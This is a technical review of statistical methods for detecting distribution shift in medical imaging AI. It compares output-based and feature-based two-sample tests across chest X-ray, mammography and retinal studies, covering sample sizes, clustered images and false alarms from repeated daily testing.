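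To simulate a shift, the team drew a batch with a chosen composition from images they had set aside. In PadChest, for example, they raised the share of patients with pneumonia from 4% to 20%, cut the share of women from 51% to 25%, or cut the share of images from one scanner from 42% to 25%. They compared each batch with a reference set of 2,000 images, except that the retinal set had 1,000 images and the mammography set had 1,000 four-image exams. They repeated every comparison 200 times with new random draws, which gives a measured detection rate of 80% a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

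In a published reply to peer reviewers, Roschewitz and colleagues give the detection rates for PadChest with batches of 1,000 images. The feature-based test in the table is MMD with a self-supervised encoder.

| Simulated change | Output-based test | Feature-based test |
|---|---|---|
| More pneumonia | 100% | 65% |
| Fewer women | 5% | 100% |
| Fewer images from one scanner | 75% | 100% |

A test with a significance level of 0.05 reports a shift 5% of the time when nothing has changed, so the output-based test's 5% detection rate when the share of women was halved is no better than chance. The longer paper reports rates below 5% for sex shifts in both chest X-ray collections. With 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the output-based test detected 25% of scanner shifts, while the feature-based test detected at least 80% with every encoder except an untrained one.

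The combined procedure, which runs both tests and corrects for the number of p-values, had an average detection rate close to 100% across the three PadChest shifts. As one reviewer pointed out, a single test sometimes beats it, because the correction makes each test stricter. But a hospital does not know in advance which kind of shift will occur, so the average matters more. With 1,000 images, the combined procedure detected nearly every shift in all the collections more than 80% of the time.

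When the team drew batches without any shift, most tests raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. In mammography, the output-based test raised somewhat more, and so, therefore, did the combined procedure. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the uneven sizes of the density classes. Another possible cause is that a woman's four mammograms tend to receive similar density scores, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula assumes that all the values are independent.

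### Why a model's scores can hide a change of patients

A change in the mix of patients affects the distribution of scores only if the groups receive different scores. If the share of women falls by 26 percentage points, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.26 times the largest gap between the men's and women's distributions. With 2,000 reference images, a batch of 1,000 and a correction for two outputs, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a shift only when the gap reaches about 5.7 percentage points. The men's and women's distributions would have to differ by about 22 points to produce that gap, which is unlikely for a pneumonia model.

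The same arithmetic explains why the change in prevalence was detected. If a model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, its output distributions for the two groups differ by at least 70 percentage points. Raising prevalence from 4% to 20% moves 16% of the patients from the healthy group to the ill group, which changes the overall output distribution by at least 11 points, about twice the required gap.

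A scanner shift falls between these cases. The output-based test detected 75% of the shifts between the two PadChest scanners, so the scanners evidently led to somewhat different pneumonia scores.

A test on image features is more likely to miss a change in how many patients have pneumonia than a change in patients' sex or the scanner used. Pneumonia may occupy a small part of an X-ray, while sex and scanner affect the whole image. The test also keeps only the 32 directions in which the features vary most, and these probably describe anatomy and image quality better than disease.

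### Which encoder to use

The feature-based results depend heavily on the encoder. In the longer paper, Roschewitz and colleagues compared five encoders on every kind of image: a network with random weights, a network trained with labels on ImageNet's everyday photographs, the monitored model itself, and two self-supervised networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on medical images of the same kind. For retinal images, they also tested RETFound.

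The monitored model's features did poorly on subtle shifts, although it is the obvious choice because the hospital already has it. When the share of women in the second chest X-ray collection fell from 44% to 25%, the test could not detect the change using features from either the monitored model or the network trained with ImageNet labels, even with large batches. With the self-supervised encoders, the test detected on average 85% of sex shifts with 250 images and 100% with 1,000.

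A pneumonia model can discard information about a patient's sex if that information does not help it detect pneumonia. SimCLR trains a network to distinguish each image from all the others, and body shape or the look of a particular scanner helps the network do this.

The self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet, which contains no X-rays, worked as well as the medical ones and sometimes better, especially on subtle shifts and small batches of chest X-rays and mammograms. A hospital could therefore download an encoder instead of training one. On the retinal images, the self-supervised encoders, including RETFound, did not differ significantly.

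One reviewer asked how one can know that an encoder has captured the attribute that matters, given that even the self-supervised encoders gave different detection rates. The reply was that all of them did better than the supervised encoders, but this does not show that any of them captured that attribute. SimCLR trains a network to ignore the alterations it makes to each image. If these include changes in contrast or blur, as they commonly do, the encoder may become less sensitive to the changes a software update makes. The scanner experiments show that enough information survived to detect a different machine, but they do not test an update to the same machine, which may be subtler.

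### From detecting a shift to identifying it

The right remedy depends on the type of shift. If only prevalence has changed, a simple adjustment to the model's probabilities may be enough. A new scanner may require adjusting the images or retraining the model. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the wrong remedy can make the model worse.

Their method for identifying the type of shift uses the different sensitivities of the two tests. If the combined procedure detects a shift, the software estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs. It then resamples the labelled reference set to match that prevalence and repeats the feature-based test. If the difference is no longer significant, it reports a prevalence shift. If the difference remains, the images themselves must have changed, which the researchers call covariate shift. The software then repeats the output-based test to check whether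 prevalence has also changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports a mixed shift; otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

To estimate the new prevalence, the software looks for weights w that satisfy the following equation as closely as possible for every class i:

P_ref(i) = (1/m) Σₓ [ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(x) ]

P_ref(i) is the share of class i in the reference set, m is the number of images in the batch, and pᵢ(x) is the model's probability that image x belongs to class i. Each weight wᵢ is the factor by which the share of class i has changed, so the estimated new share is wᵢ × P_ref(i).

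The model in the earlier example flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, in a hospital where 10% of patients are ill. If it is calibrated and gives only two scores, it assigns flagged patients a 0.47 probability of illness and the others 0.024. In a new batch, it flags 24% of patients instead of the usual 17%. Weights of 2 for illness and 0.89 for health satisfy the equation, so the software estimates prevalence at 20%, double the usual 10%.

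The conclusion is correct if images of ill and healthy patients look the same as before. But suppose prevalence is still 10% and a new scanner has made the model flag 17.8% of healthy patients. The model again flags 24% of the batch, and the software again estimates a prevalence of 20%. After resampling, the features still differ because of the scanner, while the outputs match. The software therefore reports a mixed shift, although prevalence has not changed.

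Acting on that report would make the model overstate risk even more. Only a third of the flagged patients are ill, but the model already puts their risk at 47%, and adjusting for the supposed rise in prevalence would increase that estimate to 67%. With a real model's continuous scores, the match after resampling would rarely be so exact, but a small batch might not reveal the remaining difference. A reviewer raised the general problem that poor performance on unfamiliar images can look like a change in prevalence. Comparing features as well as outputs solves only part of this problem.

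### How often the identification is right

The procedure usually gave the right answer in the simulations. The averages differ between the two versions of the paper because the longer one covers more data. In mammography, the row for 500 images is based on 250 exams, which contain 1,000 images.

| Actual shift | Images in the batch | Correct, conference version | Correct, longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
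| Prevalence | 500 | 91% | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | – | 95% |
| Scanner or sex | 500 | 87% | – |
| Scanner | 500 | – | 89% |
| Mixed | 500 | 75% | – |
| Mixed | 1,000 | – | 85% |

The conference version's figure for mixed shifts covers combinations of sex and prevalence. In the longer version, Roschewitz and colleagues report that accuracy on mixed shifts differed widely between collections, even with 1,000 images. The procedure correctly identified 97% of combined sex and prevalence shifts in one chest X-ray collection but only 75% in PadChest. For combined scanner and prevalence shifts, it correctly identified 100% on retinal images, 79% on mammograms and 77% on PadChest. Their claim that 500 images are enough for an accuracy above 80% across all shifts therefore does not hold for mixed ones.

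Small batches make the procedure less reliable, partly because it treats a difference that is no longer significant as one that has disappeared. If a batch contains too few images for the second feature-based test to detect a new scanner, the software will report only a prevalence shift. The reference set can also contain too few positive images for resampling to work well. At PadChest's prevalence of 4%, 2,000 reference images include about 80 with pneumonia. To reach a prevalence of 30%, the software must either use each pneumonia image more than seven times on average or shrink the set to about 270 images.

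Even a correct report of covariate shift leaves open whether the patients or the equipment changed. For example, in their retinal experiment, the researchers describe changes in the mix of the three collections as acquisition shifts, but the collections come from different countries and so differ in their patients as well as their cameras. The researchers suggest adding metadata such as age, sex and scanner model to narrow down the cause. Another reviewer noted that the team did not test whether choosing a remedy according to the identified type of shift improves a model.

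### The upgrade that tripled recalls

Resampling changes how often each kind of image appears, but a hospital that updates its equipment may produce images unlike any it had before. The best-documented case is a mammography software upgrade in the breast screening service of Grampian, Scotland, which roughly tripled the number of women a commercial AI would have recalled. Four machines of the same model received the upgrade on different dates.

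On each machine, the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from between 8% and 13% before the upgrade to between 24% and 39% after it. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout, so a sudden change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the jump. The researchers noticed the jump in a retrospective study and traced it to the upgrade using information stored with the images. They then set a higher decision threshold for images made after the upgrade than for those made before it.

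Nobody ran a two-sample test on these images, but a simple test on the AI's outputs would have detected the change quickly. If the AI's recall rate on one machine rises from 11% to 30%, a batch of 100 exams from that machine triggers an alarm more than 99% of the time. The batch should come from a single machine because pooling dilutes the change. If the hospital pooled exams equally from five machines and only one had the upgrade, the overall rate would rise to about 15%, and a batch of 100 would trigger an alarm only about one time in five.

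The Grampian service later used the AI on live cases. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the service paused all hardware and software changes to its machines during the study because of the earlier experience. The AI's vendor advised recalibrating the thresholds first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds from the older data.

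The AI recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to natural variation or a software change before the study began. With 10,889 women in the new study and 45,444 in the earlier one, chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. But the women attending may have changed, and the AI had been updated from version 2 to version 3. A feature-based test comparing the old and new mammograms could have helped separate these explanations, because updating the AI doesn't change the images.

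### How much the machines vary

The national audit by Mackenzie and colleagues suggests that such changes are normal in a screening service. They collected settings from 28 medical physics departments between January 2023 and February 2024. The data came from images of a phantom, a test object that physicists use to check image quality.

Machines of the same make often had different settings. Radiation doses on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard, and only about a third used the standard dose. A higher dose gives a less noisy image. Each of the five screening units with Fujifilm machines had its own image processing settings. The team also followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. One version stayed in use for ten years, while others were gone within a year or two.

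Machines with the same software version could have different processing settings, so a hospital that tracks only the version number may miss a change. Checking all the recorded settings alongside a two-sample test would take little extra work and could give the exact date of a change. But manufacturers store these settings in different places, often as codes without a key, and their release notes are not always complete.

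Mackenzie and colleagues had no patient images or AI scores, so they could not run a batch test or tell which differences matter. They plan to study next how these differences affect AI scores. In the Scottish case, they describe a fourfold rise after an update to version 1.10 of the machine's software, while the original study reports a threefold rise after a move from version 1.7 to 1.8.

Phantoms may offer a more direct check. The audit includes two images of the same phantom, taken on the same Fujifilm machine five months apart, before and after a software update. The later image has visibly higher contrast. With no patient differences to obscure the effect, one pair of images can reveal a change that a two-sample test might need hundreds of images to detect. This phantom does not closely resemble a breast, so an AI might react differently to real mammograms. De Vries and colleagues suggest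 using realistic breast phantoms to check an AI after equipment changes.

Hospitals can also set a separate threshold for each type of machine. On the Swiss mammograms, the AI flagged far more images from one device than from another. Blum and colleagues found that setting a threshold for each device reduced the number of flagged exams by nearly a third while maintaining or improving cancer detection. They compared devices already in use and did not study a change over time. Separate thresholds also require enough cancers on each device. The University of St. Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging* reports 130 cancers across the three devices, so each threshold is based on a small number of cancers.

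### Correcting the scores without labels

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose unsupervised prediction alignment, a way to restore a model's behaviour after an equipment change without new labels. The software computes the cumulative distributions of the model's scores on the reference set and on recent images from the changed machine. It then fits a function that converts each new score into the reference score with the same rank, and applies it to the scores of later images.

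Suppose a clinic flags scores above 0.6. In the reference data, 10% of cases exceed that threshold, but on a new scanner 10% of cases score above 0.75. The software converts 0.75 into 0.6 and adjusts other scores in the same way, so the clinic again flags 10% of cases. This doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. The method can therefore correct a threshold that no longer fits, but not a model that has become worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones.

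The team trained a breast cancer model and set its threshold on mammograms from Hologic machines, then applied it to mammograms from three other makes. They measured performance with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On an IMS Giotto machine, alignment raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE machines, alignment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed the index, which went from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, respectively. About 250 recent cases were enough to fit the alignment function well.

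The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images, which abruptly changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Alignment soon restored it. In this simulation, the alignment software fitted its function each week to the previous two weeks' images, so images from the first week after the update received no correction and those from the second week only a partial one.

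The method assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. If prevalence in the earlier example doubles to 20%, the share of patients the model flags should rise from 17% to 24%. Alignment would push the share back to 17%, moving some ill patients below the threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable in screening programmes, where prevalence is usually stable. They advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that staff can look for other causes.

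Alignment yields a measure of shift but no significance test. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes detecting a change in prevalence from the average absolute difference between the original and aligned scores, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. A new scanner that alters the scores would also increase this distance, so an increase is not enough to identify the cause.

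### Monitoring the scores in use

Some monitoring methods track only the AI's scores. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) followed an AI that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. They used 36,581 records from four American centres, covering April 2021 to December 2022. For each centre, they compared the histogram of scores with one from an earlier evaluation that used the same AI version, type of image and make of machine.

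The main measure was the correlation between the two histograms, with an alert set for values below 0.95. Over the whole period, the four centres had correlations between 0.975 and 0.998. No equipment changed during the study, so the team checked the method by comparing each centre with a reference for the wrong manufacturer. The correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.83, and all four would have triggered an alert.

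Aguilar and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test, and theirs is the only one of these clinical monitoring studies to apply a significance test to batches of scores. The difference was significant for only two of the four wrong references. This is surprising because, with thousands of records, the test should detect even small differences. A likely explanation is that the software compared percentages instead of counts, so the test would not have accounted for the true number of records.

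The team chose the alert limit after seeing the data, but it still fits the data imperfectly. At one centre the lowest monthly correlation was 0.923, so the rule would have raised an alert when the team judged the AI to be behaving as expected. Correlation can also miss a medically important change because the most common scores dominate it. For example, if 30% of women score 1, 20% score 2, and the shares continue to fall to 1% at score 10, the correlation is still 0.997 when the share scoring 10 triples to 3% and the share scoring 1 falls to 28%. Aguilar and colleagues added the Wasserstein distance to measure how serious a shift is, because it accounts for how far the scores have moved.

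The British trial of Google's mammography AI used an even simpler number, the share of women the AI would recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers set the thresholds using images from around 2016 and began the live phase in late 2023. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had wanted the AI's rate to exceed the human rate by no more than 2 percentage points, so they raised the thresholds.

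In the second period, the AI recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while humans recalled 4.7% at both. The new threshold met the target at the first service but not the second. The AUROC was 0.98 in both the old data and live use, so the AI still ranked the women well and the problem was the threshold.

The trial did not include a two-sample test of images or scores. In the earlier data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. Comparing the scores by machine model before the launch could have shown that one threshold would not suit both. The researchers list the newer machines as one probable cause of the shift, along with changes in the readers' habits and in the mix of cases.

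The AI's recall rate gives less information than a test of the full distribution of its scores, because it depends only on how many scores cross the threshold. But in screening, it can be compared with the human readers' recall rate for the same women. If both rates rise, the population being screened may have changed. If only the AI's rate rises, the equipment or the AI is a more likely cause.

Updating the AI can also change its scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that an older version gave the highest suspicion score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. An output-based test could signal a shift after such an update even if the images had not changed, while a feature-based test with a separate encoder would not. After an update, a hospital therefore needs to run the new version on its reference images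 before comparing further scores.

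## How many images a test needs

The number of images needed is easiest to calculate for the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), because the formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives the test's power from the classifier's true accuracy and the number of held-out images. At a one-sided significance level of 0.05, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% needs about 150 held-out images to reach 80% power, a common target. With an accuracy of 55% it needs about 620, and with 52% about 3,900. Half of the held-out images come from the reference set, so at 55% the hospital has to collect about 310 new images for the test, and more to train the classifier.

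### When only part of the batch has changed

The classifier's accuracy depends partly on how much of the batch has changed. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners one at a time, and a classifier can tell the new scanners' images from the old ones' with 90% accuracy. If the whole batch comes from new scanners, eight held-out images are enough for 80% power. If only a quarter does, the other three quarters look like reference images, so the accuracy falls to 60% and the same power requires about 150 held-out images. It requires about 620 if one eighth of the batch comes from new scanners (55% accuracy), and about 3,900 if one twentieth does (52% accuracy).

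The same rule applies to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If a share e of the batch has changed, the average that MMD compares with the reference set moves e times as far as it would if the whole batch had changed, so the squared MMD is e² times as large. Gretton and colleagues explain that with a fixed kernel, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images. Halving the share that has changed therefore roughly quadruples the number of images needed.

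This calculation assumes that both groups grow, but a hospital's reference set usually stays the same size. With 2,000 reference images and a batch of 200, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at a significance level of 0.05 raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 10.1 percentage points. To halve that threshold, the hospital would need a batch of about 1,140 images, compared with 800 if the reference set also quadrupled. No batch, however large, would bring the threshold below 3 points, so a hospital that wants to detect small changes needs a large reference set as well as large batches.

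### Three tests on retinal photographs

These formulas require a classifier accuracy or a distance that nobody knows in advance. Koch and colleagues measured detection rates directly, using 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They compared three tests: a C2ST, MMD with a deep kernel, and an output-based test that ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on their grading model's five outputs.

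For each simulated shift, the reference images came from a mixture of all patients, while the new images came from a single subgroup. The quality shift raised the share of photographs of "adequate" quality from 40% in the reference images to 100% in the new ones. The co-morbidity shift raised the share from patients with another eye disease from 10% to 100%, and the sex shift raised the share from women from 60% to 100%. In each ethnicity shift, all the new images came from one ethnic group.

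The table gives the detection rates for tests trained on 1,000 images from each side. Each column heading is the number of further images from each side used for the test itself.

| Shift | Test | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidity | C2ST | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Co-morbidity | Deep kernel | 11% | 31% | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | C2ST | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
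| Ethnicity | Deep kernel | 11% | 34% | 34% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Quality | C2ST | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Quality | Deep kernel | 8% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Sex | C2ST | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Sex | Deep kernel | 8% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The C2ST did best on the co-morbidity and quality shifts, which it detected every time with 500 training images and 500 test images from each side. It detected the sex shift no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

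The number of training images, rather than test images, limited detection of the sex shift. A classifier that could recognise a woman's retina with certainty would be 70% accurate on this shift, because 40% of the reference images come from men. About 40 held-out images would then be enough to detect the shift. But human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and a network needs a great many examples to learn how. With 30,000 training images and 500 test images from each side, the C2ST detected the shift in 79% of trials. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, that detection rate corresponds to a classifier accuracy of only about 54%.

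In their 2023 study, Koch and colleagues trained the classifier on all 78,126 photographs in their training set, including 46,684 of women. It then detected 78% of sex shifts with 100 test images and all of them with 500. More than doubling the reference data used for training, and increasing the shifted data by about half, cut the number of test images needed to about a fifth.

The ethnicity results show how the share of images that changes affects detection. With 500 test images, the C2ST detected a batch of only White patients every time after training on 100 images from each side. It needed 500 training images from each side for African and Asian patients, and it approached perfect detection for Latin American patients only with 2,000. Latin Americans supplied 70% of all the images and White patients 11%, so a batch of only Latin Americans differs much less from the reference set than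 a batch of only White patients does. Koch and colleagues write that neither of the other tests could detect the Latin American shift. This is hard to reconcile with the 100% for the deep kernel in the table, unless that row leaves the group out.

Photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret, which were absent from the reference set, were easier to detect. The C2ST needed only about 150 new images, 100 for training and about 50 for testing, plus the same number from the reference set. Checking images one at a time should also catch this fault, perhaps sooner.

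Each of these batches came entirely from one subgroup, but a clinic is more likely to see a partial change. If the share of adequate photographs rose from 40% to 50% instead of 100%, the change would be one sixth as large. To detect it about 80% of the time, the same classifier would need about 36 times as many test images, or 3,600 from each side instead of 100. It would probably also need more training images, since most of the new photographs would look like reference images.

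### Counting the training images

Published detection rates can make a C2ST seem to need fewer images than it does, because the axis of a graph often shows only the test images. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026), a comparison of recent tests, reports using n images for training and n for testing from each of two populations, so every method receives 4n images. A point at n = 500 therefore represents 2,000 images, and a hospital would have to collect 1,000 new ones.

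Including training images in the count changes the ranking for some shifts. The output-based test needs no new images for training. In Koch and colleagues' study, it detected every co-morbidity shift with 100 new images, while the C2ST needed 100 for the test and 500 for training. For the unreadable photographs, the output-based test needed about 50 new images instead of 150. Its advantage disappears when the shift hardly affects the model's predictions. In the 2023 study, it detected only 24% of quality shifts with 100 images.

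A simpler classifier may need fewer training images, but the extra test images it needs can outnumber the training images saved. On the quality shift with 100 test images, a ResNet-50 detected 81% of shifts and the smaller ResNet-18 detected 74%. A network with only four convolutional layers detected 6% with 100 test images and 18% with 500.

*Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a way to get more power from a test that relies on a weak classifier. It uses conformal methods, which evaluate a score by its rank among other scores. In experiments on distinguishing clean CIFAR-10 images from blurred, swirled or noisy ones, the new test had higher power than an ordinary C2ST for every kind of corruption, including when the researchers deliberately weakened the classifier. If that carries over to medical images, a clinic could use less of each batch to train the classifier.

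Using accuracy as the test statistic may also require more images than necessary. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that in the simple case where two normal distributions differ only in their means, the number of samples an accuracy-based test needs grows at the best possible rate. But it may still need more samples than the best test by a constant factor. According to the paper, this matters most when samples are small, images have many dimensions and the difference is slight, which are the usual conditions at a small hospital.

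### What the comparison leaves out

The poor results for MMD in the retinal experiments apply only to one version of it, which used a deep kernel on shrunken photographs. Shrinking the photographs also lowered the C2ST's detection rate for quality shifts from 81% to 45% with 100 test images.

Koch and colleagues did not try MMD with a fixed kernel on features from a ready-made encoder, which needs no training images from the batch. Roschewitz and colleagues used this test on chest X-rays and detected sex shifts reliably. In work by Badea and colleagues, a similar test with 200 X-rays in each sample detected 97% of their artificial image changes. Sex is easier to see in a chest X-ray than in a retina, so these results do not show that fixed-kernel MMD is better than a C2ST either. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same medical images with the same total number of new images.

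The choice of alarm threshold can matter as much as the choice of test. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, tested a drift score on a real difference between two hospitals, using 34 recorded features per patient instead of images. The score combined the results of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature. It separated the two hospitals perfectly when batches had 100 or more patients (an AUROC of 1.00, up from 0.82 with 25 patients). The preset threshold produced no false alarms, but it caught every batch from the second hospital only when batches had at least 500 patients. A lower threshold could have caught every batch with 100 patients, also without false alarms.

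### Adding more of one group to a batch

Kore and colleagues studied partial changes, which are closer to what a hospital would see. They compared 4,000 chest X-rays with another 4,000, using MMD on an autoencoder's 512 features, on their classifier's 14 outputs, or on both together. They enriched the second set with one kind of patient, in steps from 5% to 50%, and drew new samples ten times at each step.

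A "40% increase" in men means that the team drew 60% of the second set in the same way as the first and took the remaining 40% from men only. It does not mean that the number of men rose by 40%, or that their share rose by 40 percentage points. If half of the usual patients are men, the second set is 0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70% men.

The combined test detected a 5% enrichment with patients aged 18 to 35, but detected enrichment with patients over 65 or with inpatients only at 30%. The difference between the two age groups is smaller when measured by their shares of all patients. Young adults made up 6% of the patients, so the 5% enrichment raised their share to about 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and the 30% enrichment raised their share to about 73%. The detectable rise was therefore about 5 percentage points for young adults and 11 for patients over 65, a twofold difference, compared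 with a sixfold difference between the enrichment levels.

The remaining difference may arise because young adults' X-rays look more distinctive. Rarity alone does not explain it, because the tests detected an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than an increase in outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they think it could lead to unfairness, because a hospital might quickly detect an increase in young patients but detect an increase in old patients much later or never.

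The output-based test was nearly as sensitive as the combined one in these experiments, although it had missed sex shifts completely in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that 14 model outputs contain more information about a patient than a pneumonia prediction alone. Because findings and patient types tend to occur together, the enriched sets also differed in more than the chosen attribute, which could have made some shifts easier to detect.

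To test the effect of sample size, the team enriched the second set with men and repeated the comparison with fewer images. With 4,000 images on each side, the p-value fell below 0.05 at a 40% enrichment. With 500, it did not fall below 0.1 at any enrichment tested. This fits the square rule, under which a test with an eighth of the images can detect only changes at least √8, or about 2.8, times as large. Since 2.8 × 40% is more than 100%, even a set made up entirely of men might have escaped detection. Detecting a 20% enrichment would take about 16,000 images on each side.

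These results are rougher than detection rates because the published graphs show average p-values. An average of 0.05 could come from nine trials with a p-value near 0 and one with 0.5, in which case the test detected the shift nine times out of ten. The encoder may also be part of the reason the test needed so many images. When Roschewitz and colleagues cut the share of women from 44% to 25%, which is about the same as a 43% enrichment with men, a test on their self-supervised features detected the shift every time with 1,000 new X-rays. Scaling from the Canadian results would suggest about 3,500 on each side. The patients and hospitals differed, so this is only a hint, but changing the encoder is much easier for a hospital than waiting for more patients.

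### Several images of the same patient

All of these calculations assume that the images are independent. Two photographs of the same patient's eyes share that patient's age, ethnicity, disease and camera, so the second adds less information than a photograph of someone else. If each patient contributes k images and the scores of any two images from the same patient have correlation ρ, the average score of n images is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent scores. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 500 images give the same precision as 200 independent ones.

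The retinal collection has about four photographs per patient, but the researchers drew their test batches at random from thousands of images, so most photographs in a batch would have come from different people. The next 500 photographs at a real clinic might come from only 125 people, so the clinic would probably need more images than the table of detection rates suggests.

A test that treats images from the same exam as independent also raises too many false alarms. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of mammograms, and a batch has 200 of them from 50 exams of four images each. If the images were independent, 11 or fewer flags, or 29 or more, would occur in less than 5% of batches, so the hospital could set its alarm at those limits. Now suppose the model always flags either all four images in an exam or none. The count then crosses a limit whenever the model flags at most two exams or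 at least eight, which happens in about 23% of unchanged batches.

Real images of one patient are less alike than that, but the effect is still considerable. In simulations, *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) found that standard tests that ignored the clusters had false alarm rates of up to 14.2%, compared with the nominal 5%. With permutations that accounted for the clusters, the highest rate was 6.4%, which is within simulation error of 5%.

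*Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) gives the general rule that if all members of a cluster belong to the same group in the real data, every such permutation must keep them together. This is why Roschewitz and colleagues, who kept only one mammography exam per woman, shuffled whole exams. If patients return for further exams, the hospital should keep all of each patient's images together when shuffling.

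A C2ST needs the same care when the hospital splits its images into training and test sets. If a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set, the classifier can learn to recognise the patient and so classify the second image correctly. Its accuracy would then exceed 50% even if the distribution had not changed.

### From images to days

Kore and colleagues gathered an average of about 131 usable X-rays a day over five years. The table shows how long it would take to collect the new images for some of the results above at a site with that volume and at a small site that takes 10 images a day.

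| What the test detected | New images | 131 images a day | 10 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable retinal photographs (C2ST) | 150 | 1 day | 15 days |
| Only adequate-quality photographs, or only patients with other eye diseases (C2ST) | 1,000 | 8 days | 100 days |
| A 40% enrichment with men in chest X-rays (MMD) | 4,000 | 31 days | 13 months |
| Only women in retinal photographs, 79% of the time (C2ST) | 30,500 | 8 months | 8 years |

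The 500 images that Roschewitz and colleagues consider sufficient would take 4 days to collect at the large site and 50 at the small one. Kore and colleagues' own high-volume hospital system would need a month to collect 4,000 X-rays, although they expect a large provider to need only a few days. They warn that some uses of AI, such as cardiac MRI, have few cases a day at any hospital, and that a hospital may have to choose between frequent tests and sensitive ones. A month's delay may be acceptable for a model that sorts a reading list, but not for one whose errors could immediately change a patient's treatment.

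Larger batches make small, lasting changes easier to detect, but they can also delay the detection of large, sudden ones. Suppose a new scanner changes every image overnight, and a batch of 1,000 changed images is just enough to reveal it. At 131 images a day, a hospital that tests the latest 1,000 images would detect the change after about 8 days. If it tests the latest 4,000 instead, only a quarter of them would have changed by then, and detecting a change in a quarter of a batch takes 16,000 images. It would detect the change after about 15 days, when half of the 4,000 images have changed.

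Pooling images from several hospitals speeds up detection only if the change affects most of them. If a manufacturer combines the images from ten equally busy clinics and one of them buys a new scanner, a tenth of the images change. The test then needs 100 times as many images as it would for that clinic alone. Pooled images arrive only ten times as fast, so detection takes ten times as long. If a software update reached all ten clinics on the same day, the test would detect it ten times sooner in the pooled images than in one clinic's images.

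A site that takes few images a day may have to delete them before it has enough for a test. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray AI, kept the raw data on image quality and AI outputs for 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period, so they could not report image quality or AI outputs for that site. Under the same limit, a site that takes 10 images a day would never have more than 300 to test. If its privacy rules allow, it could store the encoder's features and the model's outputs for longer and run MMD or Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on those. This would not work for a C2ST that trains on the images themselves.

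## False alarms when the test is repeated every day

A significance level of 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a single test. A hospital that tests each day's images separately at this level can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changes. It has only a 49% chance of going two weeks without one. Larger batches give the test more power but do not reduce these false alarms.

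Many monitors instead run a daily test on the last 30 days of images, so consecutive batches share 29 days. The expected number of alarm days is still about 18 a year, but they come in runs because an unusual group of images stays in the batch for a month. For a one-sided test of a simple average, with equal numbers of images each day, the alarms would form about four runs a year, each lasting nearly five days. Staff might take five alarms in a row as confirmation of a shift, although all five come from nearly the same images.

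Using the same reference set every day also makes the test results correlated. If its 2,000 images happen to include too many older patients, every later batch will look too young. At 131 images a day, a 30-day batch contains about 3,900 images. About two thirds of the chance variation in the comparison then comes from the reference set, so one hospital might have almost no false alarms while another has them for months. A larger reference set reduces this problem.

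### The cost of correcting for 365 tests

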